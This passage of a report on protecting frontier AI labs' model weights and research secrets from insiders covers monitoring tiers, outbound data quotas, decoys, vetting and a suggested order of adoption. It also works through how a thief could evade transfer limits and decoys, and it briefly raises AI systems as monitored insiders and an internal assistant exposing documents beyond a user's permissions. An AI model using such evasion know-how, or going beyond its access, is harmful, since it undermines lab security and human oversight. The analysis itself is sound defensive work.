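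ISL4 is far more intrusive. The lab would compare door records, travel to high-risk places, unusual meetings, and the content and metadata of communications. Staff would report relationships that could expose them to pressure, get approval for foreign trips and take compulsory holidays, during which a colleague covering their work might notice something wrong. In a stronger form of file shadowing, the operating system would also mark each copy or export of a sensitive file and block unauthorised transfers.

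At ISL5, people with the most sensitive knowledge would need a government clearance or an equivalent check. They could not work on it remotely, and some might have to live on site.

Research secrets can leak in a conversation, so at ISL4 the example lab would monitor the messages of the 400 engineers who can read its most valuable code. By comparison, it would fully record 90 people to protect the weights. Monitoring the larger group would multiply the problems with outsiders' consent and protected complaints. Compartments are the better first step, since they limit what each engineer can leak.

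A lab's own AI tools can undermine compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access might show people information they have no permission to see. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a court filing in the OpenAI case. The filing alleges that Abdulrahman Alfozan used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia, but the article does not establish that he lacked permission to read them. An internal assistant should have no more access than the person using it, and its log should go to the hub.

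### What labs have published

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the version in force since 8 July, Anthropic plans to reach an "eyes on everything" state for models able to automate AI research. It would collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems.

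This plan closely resembles a hub with triggers, though the policy's description mentions only logs and doesn't specify whether they would include keystrokes or screens. The plan would also face the base-rate problem, because most of the people an AI system flags when it searches everyone's activity will be innocent.

Anthropic expects to carry out its company plan whatever its competitors do. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap gives the details, but the company describes the roadmap's goals as public targets and "not hard commitments". It does report on them. For example, *Previous goals* records that in October 2026 Anthropic completed a goal on testing its safeguards against misuse, nearly three months early.

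For the same models, Anthropic recommends that the industry reach roughly SL4 and restrict even the most privileged insiders, including the chief executive. It says it cannot commit to this alone.

Anthropic also plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which it activated in May 2025. These included a requirement that two people approve access to model weights, and early limits on outbound data. But the version of the policy then in force excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the threats ASL-3 covered, so the standard was not designed to stop a foreign agent among the people who handle the weights.

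Other labs have also published targets and some controls. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 recommended security broadly in line with SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. In June 2024, OpenAI said that some sensitive access requires several people's approval and that it limits where its research computers can send data. More recently, an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, but did not name a security level.

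Outsiders can't tell from any of this how many employees a lab records or what its software captures. In May 2025, Thiergart said labs did not publicly state which level they had reached. She estimated that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4 and some well behind. This is an informed guess, and 18 months old, but it suggests that practice then lagged behind the targets.

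### Controls that work when nobody notices a theft

In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues make the limit on outbound data the last line of defence. RAND suggests similar limits from SL3 upwards.

One of RAND's options for SL3 limits each researcher to one gigabyte of output a month and allows perhaps 50 accounts at most. At that rate, one thief would need 167 years to copy a two-terabyte model. But RAND warns that a much smaller copy could still be dangerous. A thief might store each number less precisely, or take only the most useful parts of the model. RAND therefore advises treating the model as at least ten times smaller than it is. One thief would then need about 17 years, and 50 working together would need four months.

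The quota also conflicts with RAND's suggested limit of 1 per cent a year, which would be 20 gigabytes for this model. Fifty full quotas come to 600 gigabytes. A lab should choose a safe total first and then divide it among its researchers. Under RAND's limit, each of the fifty researchers would get about 33 megabytes a month.

The SL4 limit of 5 per cent would allow 100 gigabytes a year, or about 3.2 kilobytes per second, which is roughly 800 tokens of text at four bytes each. If one protected site served all 3,000 employees, each employee would get about 23,000 tokens a day, which a coding agent writing 60 tokens a second would use in just over six minutes. The limit would disrupt ordinary work, though compressing the text would help.

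To save capacity, Thiergart and colleagues also suggest keeping a model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only the answer. Another of their suggestions is to have the lab's strongest model write experiment plans that weaker models carry out elsewhere. The approach assumes that the weights are much larger than the output people need, and RAND notes that it could fail if small models become dangerous.

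If data transfers are limited, a thief has to get around the limit by changing the settings, carrying a drive out of the building or recruiting the people who approve large transfers. Monitoring for these activities is a much narrower task than monitoring everything an engineer does, and a delay can replace some of it. At SL4, RAND recommends waiting at least 24 hours before any change to the code that controls access to the weights, so that someone who has taken over several employees' laptops can't approve a malicious change overnight.

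Decoys also reduce the need to watch people. At SL3, RAND suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has a reason to use. Opening the copy raises an alert, and few innocent people would open it, so unusually few alerts should be false. But many experts consider decoys ineffective, and an insider who knows where the real weights are can ignore the fake ones. For research secrets, ISL4 includes making small differences between copies of a document to identify whose copy leaked.

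For weights, then, outbound limits and fewer people with access should protect a lab better than recording more screens.

### Practices by level

In the table, **R** marks a recommendation from either of RAND's reports, **D** marks material from the SL5 draft, and **I** marks an inference from the evidence in earlier sections. The columns on what each practice depends on and whether it transfers contain only inferences.

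| Practice | What it depends on | Does it transfer? | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Keystrokes** | Control of the machine, and notice | Yes | Terminal sessions on weight systems; laptops only under focused observation (I) | Laptops of administrators and people with direct access to weights (I) | Machines where people write and approve code for the enclave (I) |
| **Screens** | Control of the machine, and notice | Yes | Only under focused observation (I) | Workstations where people approve code or view results (I) | The same workstations, inside secure rooms (I) |
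| **Application content** | Control of the application, notice and sometimes outsiders' consent | Mostly | A sample of interactions with the weights (R) | Communications of staff who handle critical research secrets (R) | The same (R) |
| **File shadowing** | Control of laptops, servers and storage | Yes | Labels on sensitive files and limits on where they can go (R) | Tracking of copies and exports by the operating system (R) | Two people check each physical transfer between research compartments (R) |
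| **Triggers** | Good logs and enough analysts | Yes | Anomaly detection and behavioural baselines (R) | An alert for any unfamiliar communication from weight systems (R) | The same (R), though a trained spy may avoid them (I) |
| **Agreements and banners** | Legal advice and honest wording | Yes, with changes | Notice that the lab monitors work with weights (R); a login banner (I) | Duties to report relationships and get approval for travel (R) | Special rules for custodians, including after they leave (D) |
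| **Hub** | Lawful use of company records, and outside oversight | Mostly, but without government records | A small group from security, personnel and legal (I) | A team that compares door, travel, meeting and communication records (R) | Regular work with counterintelligence agencies (I) |
| **Clearance-based vetting** | Government records and decisions | No, though private checks can replace part of it | Private background checks and repeat screening (R) | A version of the nuclear reliability programme (R), without most medical checks (I) | A clearance or equivalent check for the most sensitive research (R) |

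A lab that wants to protect only its weights can leave out the SL4 entries on staff communications and relationships, because they come from the research on secrets.

The sources also differ on how often to repeat vetting. RAND recommends screening people with access to weights every six months at SL3, while the SL5 draft calls for rescreening its most trusted custodians every 13 months. The draft's checks are deeper and continue between screenings, so the longer interval may be reasonable. A lab without continuous checks should use the six-month interval.

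### An order of adoption

RAND generally advises labs to finish one level before investing heavily in the next. The following order, which is an inference, fits that advice, gives a lab the most protection early, and leaves the most intrusive recording until last.

1. **Find and log every copy of the weights, and give each person their own account.** Every later step depends on knowing where the files are and who opened them.
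2. **Reduce access, require two people's approval and limit outbound data.** These controls work without an analyst, and they leave fewer people to record.
3. **Update the agreements and banners, and appoint someone outside the hub to approve closer monitoring.** Both have to be ready before the recording starts.
4. **Introduce background checks and a proper procedure for people who leave.** Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' experts thought that even amateur attackers could exploit former employees.
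5. **Track sensitive files and set a few fixed triggers.** A block on unapproved exports and a decoy copy would be good ones to start with. They collect few private messages.
6. **Set up a small hub.** By now it will have alerts to investigate, and employees will need somewhere to report concerns.
7. **Record work sessions on weight systems, then screens and keystrokes for the few people with direct access.** These recordings are useful only once notice, approval and analysts are in place.

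A lab more worried about research secrets should create compartments at the second step. Otherwise, it would have to track files across the whole company.

Some SL4 and SL5 measures take years, so a lab that might need them should start on them alongside its other security work. Secure rooms need planning and construction, and chip makers have to design some security features into the hardware long before anyone can buy it. Talks with the government about vetting could also take a long time.

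### Does competition leave time for security?

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. AsiaOne reports that some OpenAI employees raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board, and concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

A few former and current staff hold this view, and OpenAI disputes it. One person familiar with the company said it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August. If that is true, a leading lab can find the time once it considers the problem serious enough.

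Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pausing development if it could not put the required protections in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company now argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because otherwise a careful developer could fall behind and leave less careful ones in the lead.

Competition is a reasonable argument against air-gapped networks and strict compartments, which would slow research every day. It is a weak reason to skip a login banner, a file-tracking system or a rule against uploads to personal accounts. Competition is also a reason for security, since a rival that steals a training method benefits without paying to develop it.

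Even Thiergart, who wants much stronger security, argued that government clearances are too slow for AI companies and that the compartments typical of government programmes would reduce productivity too much. The SL5 Task Force therefore aims to give labs the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to let them adopt it within six months of deciding to. A lab could build the rooms and order the hardware now while its researchers continue to work normally.

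That date may still be too late, because the models that most need SL5 could be built before the protection is ready. The draft is mainly for labs close to automating AI research, and it notes that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

A lab probably cannot reach SL5 alone. RAND expected SL5 to require help from the national security community, and Thiergart said that it, unlike the levels below it, needs industry and government to work together. RAND and Thiergart differ on who could do the work. RAND's ISL5 would reserve some research for people cleared by a single country, such as the United States, while Thiergart thinks labs have no time to replace their many foreign researchers.

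Experts disagree about whether the higher levels are worthwhile. Some told RAND that the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others said that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recruited 20 workshop participants for their 2026 research, but only one had expertise in AI research, so the findings are better evidence about threats than about lost productivity.

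A lab could measure both sides of this trade-off itself. To test security, it could follow RAND's recommendation to give a skilled outside team employee credentials and see how far it gets. To measure how much an enclave slows research, the lab could move one research team into a trial enclave for three months and compare its progress with that of a similar team outside.
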